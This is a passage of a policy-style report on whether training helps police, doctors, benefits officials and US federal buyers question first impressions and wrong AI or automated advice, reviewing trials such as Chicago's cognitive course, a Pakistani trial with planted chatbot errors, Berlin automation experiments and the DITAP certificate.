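Officers also did about 12 exercises in a simulator, where they spoke to life-size figures on a screen and could use modified weapons. After each one, trainers asked the officers what they had seen, what else it could have meant and what they had missed. About 60 per cent of the scenarios were threatening, so officers could not do well just by learning to relax.

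A lottery assigned 1,059 of 2,070 officers to the course, and attendance was compulsory for them. Commanders could still keep officers on duty, and some officers were ill or on leave, but 990 attended at least one session. The 1,011 officers not assigned to the course took other police courses, because everyone needed 32 hours of training that year. The trial therefore compares this course with ordinary police training rather than with no training.

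### What Chicago's officers did afterwards

Four months after the course, 1,696 officers from both groups took a set of tests. One was a short video in which a driver jumps out of his car during a police stop and runs to a rear door. Small details show that he is near a hospital. Among trained officers, 64 per cent suggested that he might need help, compared with 58 per cent of the control group. In another test, officers judged photos of possible crimes, such as somebody reaching through a car window. Trained officers remembered more details that contradicted their own conclusion, and reached that conclusion slightly faster.

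In the simulator, trained officers were about 6 percentage points more likely to fire at people who posed a direct threat, and no more likely to fire at others. This matches Course B in the earlier example of purchasing officers, where training improved judgement and didn't just make officers more cautious. But the trained officers had also used the simulator more during the course, which may have helped them.

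The table shows how the trained officers differed from the control group in police records. "Discretionary" arrests are those for offences such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer. They often follow from irritation and make up about 2 per cent of all arrests.

| | Control group, months 1–4 | Difference, months 1–4 | Difference, months 5–8 | Difference, months 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
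| Uses of non-lethal force (per 1,000 officers per month) | 38.1 | −9.0 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Discretionary arrests (per 1,000 officers per month) | 36.8 | −8.4 | −9.2 | +0.5 |
| Days off for injury (per officer per month) | 1.18 | −0.58 | −0.10 | +0.33 |

In the first four months, force and discretionary arrests both fell by 23 per cent. Trained officers were as active as the others on a combined measure that included traffic stops, recovered guns and other arrests, so they had not simply stopped working. Over the whole year, force fell by 12 per cent and discretionary arrests by 18 per cent. The estimates for the later months are too imprecise to show when the benefits ended. Dube and colleagues conclude that officers would need refreshers.

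Trained officers also arrested 11 per cent fewer Black people in the first four months, while their arrests of other people hardly changed. The course barely mentioned race. Dube and colleagues suggest that interrupting a stereotype's effect on a decision works better than trying to change the stereotype.

### How firm the Chicago results are

The fall in use of force amounts to about 37 fewer entries in the records of roughly 1,000 trained officers over four months. With numbers that small, the plausible range runs from a fall of nearly half to no change. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 5 per cent of such trials, which is right at the usual limit for statistical significance. The same is true of the difference in arrests.

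In *Arresting Flexibility*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that these results are weaker than they look. The researchers' analysis plan listed at least 43 outcomes and did not say which months would count. With so many combinations of outcomes and months, some will be statistically significant by chance, and researchers can honestly come to believe that those were the sensible ones all along. For instance, if the training had no effect, a difference in force at least as large as the one measured over the full twelve months would still occur about 15 per cent of the time.

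Dube and colleagues replied that they focused on four months because officers took the other tests then. That is reasonable, but the plan dates from August 2021, just after those tests ended, and could have specified the four-month focus.

The injury result deserves the least trust. The plan did not mention injuries, and the effect had changed direction by the end of the year. Dube and colleagues listed injuries as a main outcome only when they entered the trial in a public registry in July 2023. Yet the claim that the course pays for itself depends on this result. The course cost $807 to $864 per officer and, by the researchers' estimate, saved about $1,060 in days off.

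The course probably did change behaviour for some months, since the test results and police records are consistent and discretionary arrests fell as much in months 5 to 8 as in the earlier months. But the 23 per cent figure may well be too high. The researchers designed the course themselves, so a repeat by another team would be especially useful. That may soon be possible, because J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Ohio's police training commission has approved the course for use across the state.

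### Why the two results are hard to compare

The New York researchers looked at whom the police acted against, while the Chicago researchers mainly counted how often officers acted. Because the two trials measured different things, comparing them is not enough to conclude that practice works and telling people about bias does not.

Suppose officers in one district use force on 80 Black people and 20 white people a year. A course makes them more careful with everybody, and the figures fall to 60 and 15. The Chicago researchers would have counted 25 fewer uses of force. The New York researchers would have found no change, because they measured the Black share of the total, which is still 80 per cent.

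Chicago's fall in arrests of Black people would have been easy to miss in New York in a year of other reforms. It lowered the Black share of all arrests from about 77 to 75 per cent. New York's trial had seven times as many officers, but its lottery covered only ten groups of commands, whereas researchers in Chicago could compare individual officers who worked the same shifts in the same district.

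Besides using a different method, Chicago's course had twice as many hours as New York's, spread over months, and a much narrower aim, which was to teach officers to notice and correct one kind of mistake. Any of these differences could explain a better result in Chicago. Compulsion and enjoyment probably don't, because both forces required attendance and officers in both cities rated their course highly.

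Still, the Chicago trial addresses part of the problem found in the New York trial, where officers left the class knowing more about bias but many later made no attempt to use what they had learned. Chicago's officers practiced doubting their first impressions until they could do it under pressure, and months later they did it on unfamiliar material.

### Questioning a first impression at a desk

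Other officials also have to question a first impression quickly. In the benefits office described earlier, the first impression is the system's fraud flag, and automation bias may lead the official to accept it. A course could explain that tendency in an hour. Under the Chicago approach, officials would instead review old claims, some fraudulent and some wrongly flagged, and give an innocent and a guilty explanation for each, with supporting details. They would then compare answers with colleagues and learn how each case turned out.

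In Chicago, trained officers did not take longer to reach a decision, so an official with a full caseload might be able to use the habit too. But an official at a screen lacks the cues, such as a raised voice or a racing pulse, that can prompt an officer on the street to think again.

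## Doctors trained in AI who were given wrong AI advice

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error, which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). In an omission error, the machine misses a problem and so does the person relying on it. In a commission error, the machine gives wrong advice and the person follows it. A benefits official makes an omission error by paying a fraudulent claim because the system did not flag it, and a commission error by stopping an honest family's payments because the system wrongly flagged them.

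The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and participants with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

Too much distrust is also dangerous. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this output. A useful course would therefore have to improve people's judgement, like Course B in the purchasing example, and not just make them suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that tests of AI skills should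 measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors.

### How far doctors resemble officials

Some of the most direct evidence on people trained to use AI comes from doctors. A doctor reading a chatbot's diagnosis is in much the same position as an official reading a fraud flag. Both have a case file, a suggestion that is usually right, limited time and responsibility for the result.

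Several important differences between doctors and officials suggest that officials would do worse. Doctors have studied diagnosis for years and can often recognise a wrong answer from their own knowledge, whereas an official may have no way to tell whether a claim is fraudulent except by investigating it. Doctors also usually choose whether to consult a chatbot, but officials see a flag without asking for it and may need a supervisor's approval to set it aside.

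However, people may check AI advice more carefully at work than in the experiments, where the patients are invented and a mistake harms nobody. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers have an incentive to finish quickly.

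Expertise only partly protects doctors against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

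### Three planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants were doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The training was more than twice as long as New York's class on bias and dealt directly with the danger that the trial tested.

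Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. Twenty-two doctors were randomly assigned to receive the chatbot's original recommendations. The other 22 received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the participants in each group consulted the advice.

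According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors named three possible diagnoses for each patient, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three doctors graded each answer without knowing which group it came from.

The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. The first group chose the right main diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent in the second.

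### Why the gap is 12 points or 14

The two average scores differ by 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues estimate the effect at 14.0 points, with a plausible range from 8.3 to 19.7. Their estimate comes from a statistical model. Such models usually adjust for differences between cases and between doctors, so that a group doesn't look better just because it included stronger doctors or finished more of the easy cases. The 11.6-point difference lies well inside the model's range, so the conclusion is the same with either figure.

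Both figures understate the damage a wrong recommendation did, because they average over all six cases and only three contained planted errors. If the other three cases went equally well in both groups, the raw loss was about 23 points per case with an error. About 30 per cent of the doctors did not consult the chatbot. If the errors had no effect on them, those who did consult it lost about 33 points per case with an error. The same calculation, with the same kind of assumption, applies to a course that only some people attend.

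The trial was small, and it does not show how often chatbots mislead doctors in practice, because the researchers chose the errors and put them in half the cases. A doctor would not keep using a real tool that was wrong that often. However, a lower error rate might not make people better at catching errors, since a doctor who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

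### What the trial shows about training

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to wrong AI advice, but not that the training did nothing. To measure the training's effect, the researchers would also have needed untrained doctors, some given advice with the planted errors and some given advice without them.

Suppose that untrained doctors would also have scored 85 per cent with sound advice. If the planted errors would have lowered their score to 73 per cent, the course gave no protection. If they would have lowered it to 50 per cent, the course prevented about two-thirds of the drop. The results for the 44 trained doctors are consistent with both possibilities.

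Twenty hours of training is more than most mandates require, yet wrong AI advice still made doctors perform worse by a margin that a hospital could not ignore. An agency that relies on trained reviewers to catch a system's mistakes should expect them to miss some.

### Trained doctors with and without AI

Doctors trained in AI can also benefit greatly from using it. In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers trained 60 doctors in Pakistan, then randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot and the usual resources or the usual resources alone. Among the 58 who finished, the average score was 71.4 per cent with the chatbot and 42.6 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case, so extra time does not explain the difference.

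But the chatbot working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The doctors must have missed some of its good advice, either because they asked the wrong questions or because they preferred their own answers. More trust in the AI would have helped the AI-trained doctors in this companion trial, but it would have hurt those in the trial with the planted errors, who already accepted too much wrong advice. A course that simply raises or lowers trust would therefore not be enough.

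The companion trial provides some indirect support for training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning in an earlier randomized study, and suggests that AI tools may help more when doctors also get AI training. But the two studies used different doctors and cases, and neither randomly assigned doctors to training.

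### Wrong advice from a machine or from anyone

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect in the trial with planted errors comes from wrong information in general. A doctor who received a misleading note from a colleague would probably also do worse. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same wrong recommendations under a human expert's name.

Kahn and colleagues compared advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from a human analyst, in a different setting. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Among 702 members of the public aged 25 or under, people changed their answer 12.1 per cent of the time after AI advice and 11.1 per cent after human advice, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was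 reliable in the full sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, so the AI label may have some effect of its own.

Why a doctor or official believed wrong advice makes little difference to the patient or claimant, but it matters more for course design. If people follow bad advice from any confident source, practice in checking claims against the file will help more than lessons about how AI works. AI does add a problem of scale, because a faulty system can repeat its mistake in every office that uses it, while a mistaken colleague affects only the cases they handle.

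### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Researchers in Berlin did vary the training. In their experiments, students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges that showed tank levels and gas flows, but had other tasks to do at the same time.

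Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures of the aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. People who checked less were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The researchers concluded that experiencing failures reduces this risk but may not remove it.

The companion experiment by Bahner and colleagues compared this experience with a warning alone, which is roughly what an awareness course provides. The researchers again recruited 24 students and excluded one. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During practice, half the students also met two faults that the aid did not report, and the experimenter showed them which ones they had overlooked. In the test, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Among students who had only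 received the warning, 80 per cent overlooked it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had already experienced misses.

When the aid missed another fault a little later, the two groups did about equally well. The first group had learned from one real failure what it had not learned from the warning. But a real claimant could be harmed if officials learn this way.

The training did not help students with the other kind of error, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74 per cent of the students followed it, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. The pattern was reversed in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, where students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn which part of a machine to distrust, so a course has to include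 each kind of failure that matters.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested commission errors with a larger group of 88 students. All had passed a test of finding faults without the automated aid, and the researchers told them to always check its diagnoses. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis early in the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid then gave every student a wrong one.

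| Error in the final test | Students who had only been warned | Students who had met the same kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed (Bahner and colleagues) | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second (Bahner and colleagues) | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | 20% | 5% |

The last row represents 9 and 2 people out of 44, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. But its direction matches the earlier experiments, and the students who had only received the warning knew how to find the fault themselves.

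### Looking without seeing

Reichenbach and colleagues also recorded which gauges each student opened before accepting the wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who accepted it, 6 had not opened every relevant gauge. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had just seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low.

Logs are a weak way for employers to check oversight because, like completion rates, they record only that a step took place. In a benefits office, a log might show that an official opened a claimant's payslips before confirming a flag, even if the official took in nothing on them. A better check is to put a few known errors into the official's normal caseload and count how many the official catches, much as employers test staff with fake phishing emails.

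It is unknown how long the benefit of encountering a failure lasts. The students' trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking nearly everything, which suggests that the habit of checking outlasted their loss of trust. However, this was a single session of no more than about two hours, and an official might go months between a course and the next serious error. The two papers also do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so some may have become generally suspicious.

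In their review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) state that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the results of the Berlin experiments, which Manzey also worked on. Instructions alone did little there, while experience of failures made errors rarer but did not eliminate them.

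### Cadets and schoolchildren

More recent studies have looked at more ordinary AI education. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all students learn about working with AI. On the easier aircraft, where careful people could see the right answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the 702 young members of the public, after adjustment for factors such as age and skill at the task.

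The cadets were better than everyone else at resisting bad advice, but they rejected correct advice just as often. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the AI-advised trials.

It is also unclear whether the AI lessons explain the difference. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they differ from other young people in many ways. In practice rounds without advice, they were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and people who can do the task need less help. The adjustment only partly accounts for this. The public also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI errors widely familiar, while the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training caused the difference.

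*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test of training. At a French middle school, 76 pupils attended a two-hour workshop on chatbots and 40 did not. The workshop covered why chatbots make mistakes, and the pupils practised guessing whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the result and improving the prompt.

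Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot for six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent in the other group. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the other group. They accepted good prompts almost as often as the others (74 against 79 per cent, a gap that chance could explain), so the workshop seems to have improved their judgement more than it raised their general suspicion.

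The school chose which classes attended according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Two days is also a short interval. What pupils said about their own understanding of AI did not reliably predict how they behaved, which is relevant to anyone who evaluates courses by questionnaire.

### Warnings on the screen

An employer can also change what the machine shows. In the longest of the phishing trials, warnings on suspicious emails worked far better than the training page. An AI system could similarly display confidence levels or mark the outputs that most need checking.

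*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI expressed doubt, for example by starting with "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the phrasing. Such signals can help only if the system's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong, and they make things worse when it is confidently wrong. A permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives no information about the particular case, so people will probably learn to ignore it.

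The evidence that explanations protect people from wrong AI advice is poor. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), studies have found that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent explanation makes even a bad answer look better. Explanations seem to help when they make the advice easier to check. A flag that reads "irregular earnings pattern" gives a benefits official little to check, but a flag that points to two payslips that seem inconsistent lets the official look at them and notice that one covers a five-week month.

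Employers can also require people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This protects people from being misled by a wrong answer, but it may also make them stick to their first judgement. Participants in the aircraft experiment had to decide first, which might be one reason they rejected so much correct advice.

Training and displays may work best together. The recommendations in the aircraft experiment carried a label saying that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for the well-tested adviser (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the young members of the public responded about equally to both. People may need some education about why testing matters before such a label can influence them. This comparison has the same weakness as the others between cadets and the public, but the idea is worth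 testing in a trial that assigns training and labels each at random.

### Dutch officials and advice that fits a stereotype

Evidence from public administration is more reassuring about blind trust in machines. In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to judge a teacher's performance. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert that the teacher would do badly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

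This shows only that people gave the machine's advice no extra weight, and they may still have been bad at spotting a wrong prediction. The result also fits the objection that any adviser can mislead people.

The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It undermines the usual argument for keeping a human in charge, that the human will correct the machine's unfair decisions. An official who shares the machine's bias against a group will correct the mistakes that favour the group and accept the ones that harm it.

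A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that discriminated against people of foreign origin. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. Like the Berlin students, the officials had seen an automated system fail. One experiment can't confirm that explanation or show how long any added alertness lasted.

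A trial with Dutch police officers supports the idea that agreement with a system's advice matters more than faith in technology. In *‘Just like I thought’*, officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and the system's explanations did not affect their trust.

Officials are likely to miss errors that confirm what they already suspect, so a course's practice cases should include plausible flags, some right and some wrong, on the kinds of people officials tend to distrust. Trainers will be tempted to show that a system makes mistakes by using absurd ones, such as a fraud flag on a claimant who has died, but officials would catch those anyway.

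## Certificates and courses for US officials who buy digital and AI systems

Officials who buy AI systems make their judgements before anyone sees the systems' output, such as a fraud flag or a diagnosis. To prepare its buyers, the US government requires some officials who handle large digital contracts to earn a certificate by completing a six-month course. A 2022 law also requires it to offer AI training to its acquisition workforce, the federal staff who plan, award and manage contracts.

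### A six-month course in buying digital services

The course grew out of the troubled launch of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website. Dimaapi's *Upskilling the Workforce on Digital Information Technology Acquisition* recounts that President Obama responded by founding the U.S. Digital Service in 2014. This small team of technologists helped agencies with their most important online services. The U.S. Digital Service's *Transforming Federal IT Procurement through Digital IT Acquisition Training* put much of the blame for slow government technology on agencies' practice of writing out every requirement before any user had tried the product, then signing inflexible contracts lasting several years.

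The team and the White House office that sets purchasing policy held a public competition for a company to design a course for contracting staff. The first class began in October 2015, and 54 people graduated over roughly the next two years. A 2016 survey of 24 agencies suggested that as many as 6,500 people needed the training.

Digital IT Acquisition Professional training (DITAP) takes about 80 hours spread over six months. Students need at least two years' experience in federal contracting and meet online in classes of 25 to 30, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Digital IT Acquisition Professional Training Program (DITAP)*. Dimaapi, a contract specialist at the Department of Education, took it between October 2023 and April 2024. His class worked through case studies based on real events, gave a group presentation and shadowed a company's digital team. Each student also interviewed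 two influential people in their agency's purchasing hierarchy. DITAP has the length, spacing and realistic practice that yearly awareness courses lack.

In 2018 the White House decided to make the certificate compulsory. From fiscal year 2022, contracting staff needed it to work on digital purchases above $7 million, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Improving how the government buys technology*. In October 2022 a memo (U.S. Digital Service, 2022) acknowledged that Covid-19 had made it hard to send people on the course. Staff had a year from the start of such an assignment to qualify, and the memo encouraged those without the certificate to ask their agencies to waive that deadline. An agency that neither trained its staff nor granted waivers would be "out of compliance". The memo named no penalty, but it warned that such an agency was more likely to manage its contracts badly.

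The Federal Acquisition Institute's *Digital Services Credential (DITAP)*, last modified in July 2026, still requires the course for certified contracting professionals who work on mainly digital purchases above a threshold set in the federal purchasing regulation. It only encourages project managers to attend, and it does not cover the Defense Department, which runs its own training. The certificate expires after three years.

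Agencies have to pay for most places. The Federal Acquisition Institute, which trains civilian buyers, occasionally sponsors free classes, which typically fill within 30 minutes of the announcement.

The number of graduates has grown, but probably not to 6,500. ICF's *Digital IT Acquisition Professional (DITAP) Certification Program* reports more than 500 graduates from over 65 agencies. ICF is one of six companies and schools authorised to teach the course. The U.S. Digital Service has collected graduates' names from all six to track the total, but its page on the programme does not give that total.

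### What graduates say about the course

Early official figures on DITAP's effect were self-reported. Of the graduates of the first classes, 71 per cent said colleagues had approached them to apply their knowledge, and 81 per cent said they had become more visible as specialists in digital services. ICF reports that over 89 per cent of its participants were committed to applying what they had learned.

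The 71 per cent figure is the most useful, because it concerns something that happened at work. If all 54 graduates answered, it represents about 38 people. But agencies probably sent people to the pilot classes who were already interested in technology, and colleagues may have been asking them for advice before they went. A commitment to apply a lesson is also weak evidence of later behaviour. Many New York police officers, for example, made no attempt to use their bias training. None of these figures covers the contracts that graduates later signed.

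The course content also became outdated. In August 2024 the government paid $3.1 million to have it refreshed. According to the contract notice, reprinted in SAM Daily's *DITAP Course Refresh* (2024), the shared core materials dated from about 2014 and nobody had updated or critically reviewed them in nearly a decade. The core materials for a compulsory certificate in buying modern technology therefore predated ChatGPT by about eight years, though individual providers may have added newer material of their own.

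### The AI Training Act

Congress dealt with AI separately. The U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), usually called the AI Training Act, gave the Office of Management and Budget one year to set up an AI training programme and told it to provide one at least annually after that. The programme must serve civilian staff who work in any of these fields:

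- programme management
- planning, research, development, engineering, testing and evaluation of systems
- procurement and contracting
- logistics
- cost estimating

Agency heads can add other employees. The Act leaves out the Defense Department and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons.

The programme must cover how AI works, its main technical features, its benefits for government, its risks (including discrimination and threats to privacy), ways to reduce those risks, and future trends. The Office must update it at least every two years, which should keep it from being neglected as DITAP was. The Act also encourages interactive teaching with technologists and scholars. It expires in October 2032.

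The Act requires the Office to provide training but does not require anybody to attend or pass a test, which limits what the Act can achieve. Its list of topics is also a limit, because most of them are background knowledge. The item closest to a buyer's daily work refers to efforts to "identify AI that is reliable, safe, and trustworthy". The list does not mention comparing bids, writing test terms or negotiating over data.

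The Act requires the Office to measure participation and collect feedback, which covers only reaction, the first level of Kirkpatrick's model. The Office could comply fully for ten years without learning whether the training had improved any purchases.

Federal buyers can get some training on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes monthly meetings for federal staff on topics such as the rules for buying AI and the products on the market. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, runs the meetings. GAO does not report how many people attend. The Federal Acquisition Institute's *Federal Credentials* lists one credential devoted to AI, which covers prompt engineering, the skill of writing instructions for an AI system. That skill may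 help officials use a chatbot, but buyers need to be able to judge whether to buy a system in the first place.

On 5 June 2025, Representative Nancy Mace introduced a bill to change the programme, the AI Training Extension Act. According to the bill tracker Congress.wiki, it would put GSA in charge, extend the training to managers, supervisors and staff in data and technology jobs, and require the programme to use participants' feedback when it updates the content. Including supervisors makes sense given the Ghanaian trial, in which the hierarchy may have discouraged trained constables. But Congress.wiki lists no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

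### How much good buyers matter

The case for training buyers often starts with the large differences in how well they buy. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2017) studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. They focused on ordinary goods, for which a buyer's job is simply to get a low price. Many officers work for several organisations, and many organisations use several officers, so the researchers could see what happened to prices when, for example, a hospital changed its officer.

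Prices fell sharply when an organisation switched to a more effective officer. Officers and their organisations together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in what the Russian state paid for similar goods, with each responsible for roughly half of that. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as the buyer at the 75th percentile, the state would have spent about 12 per cent less, or $10 billion a year.

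AI systems are harder to compare than printer paper, so a study of complex purchases is more relevant. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) analysed US federal contracts for services and construction between 2010 and 2015. It measured the competence of 96 bureaus, which are units within federal agencies, by how highly staff rated the quality of their own unit's work.

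Staff at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave their units the highest competence ratings, yet those agencies had worse delays and cost overruns than Veterans Affairs and Justice, which had the lowest ratings. The most likely reason is that competent bureaus handle more difficult contracts.

To separate the effect of competence from that of contract difficulty, Decarolis and colleagues used deaths among relatively young, well-paid employees. Such deaths weaken a bureau for reasons unrelated to how difficult its contracts are. The researchers estimated how much the deaths lowered a bureau's ratings and worsened its contracts, then used both results to calculate the effect of competence. By their estimate, a bureau one standard deviation more competent has 23 per cent fewer days of delay, 29 per cent lower cost overruns and about half as many renegotiations. Bringing every bureau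 up to the level of one in the top tenth would cut overruns by about $2.6 billion a year.

The method assumes that a death affects contracts only by making the bureau less competent. This assumption is easier to accept because the researchers define competence as everything that helps an office do its job. But that definition also makes the result hard to use when designing a course.

### Why this does not show that courses create skill

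Neither study tested training. An officer who pays 12 per cent less than a colleague may be more experienced, more honest or fonder of haggling. Best and colleagues found that effective buyers set lower maximum prices and let more firms into their auctions. A course could recommend both habits, but other officers might not adopt them.

The American study measures what a bureau loses when an experienced colleague dies, and it would be surprising if 80 hours of classes added as much. Its evidence also suggests that cooperation within the office matters more than individual skill, though the researchers regard this evidence as suggestive because they cannot use deaths to separate the effects of cooperation, skill and incentives. On VoxEU, an economics site, they suggested that skills and incentives may matter most through their effect on cooperation. In the 2020 paper they call certificates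 for individual contracting officers welcome but possibly insufficient, and propose certifying whole offices, including how they organise purchases and how managers run them.

*Workload and R&D procurement* (2022) summarises an argument by Warren that busier contracting officers have less time for each task, so they write worse specifications and get poorer results. A busy office that sends someone on an 80-hour course has to cover that person's work.

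The government could test whether DITAP creates skill, at little extra cost, by assigning free places by lottery. At present, places go to the officials who reply first. If 600 officials applied for ten free classes of 30 over a few years, a lottery would produce 300 officials with a place and 300 comparable officials without one. The federal contract database that Decarolis and colleagues used records nearly every contract, along with later changes to its cost and schedule. After a few years, researchers could compare the two groups' overruns and delays, which the Ugandan study of procurement officers did not measure. Some officials who lost the lottery would probably take a paid class, but researchers could adjust for attendance.

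### Thirteen AI purchases

In its review, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at GSA, and also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department. Officials at all five agencies described difficulties in six areas: access to experts, data rights, slow purchasing procedures, requirements, testing and cost. GAO chose the purchases to cover a range of systems and contracts, so the sample does not indicate how common each problem is. GAO also did not compare trained buyers with untrained ones. But the cases are specific enough to judge whether a course might have prevented the problems.

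A course would probably have helped most with data rights. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that finds damaged buildings in aerial photographs, but did not obtain the rights it needed to share the results with state governments and other federal agencies. A buyer who had learned to ask about sharing could have negotiated those rights before signing. Officials on Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find possible targets in images, spent two days on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff and still wanted more training.

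Training officials could also correct some mistakes about cost. Army officials told GAO that buyers often budget for training an AI model but overlook the computing infrastructure needed to run it. But the Army did not need a course to reject targeting software priced at around $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

Lack of skill only partly explains poor requirements. The Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries because the contracts had not clearly specified them. They have since written more precise terms. A trained buyer might have foreseen the problem, but would still have had to persuade superiors who cared more about speed.

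Testing is difficult for a different reason. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, told GAO that AI has no well-defined universal tests because the systems vary so much. Trainers therefore have no standard test to teach, but they can teach buyers to try several products on the same tasks before committing, as GSA does with chatbots.

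A course can do little about the other two problems. VA officials buying a system to help assess benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. A federal cybersecurity team said that a lack of access to data scientists had caused delays. Eighty hours of training can teach a contracting officer when to consult a data scientist, but the agency still has to employ one.

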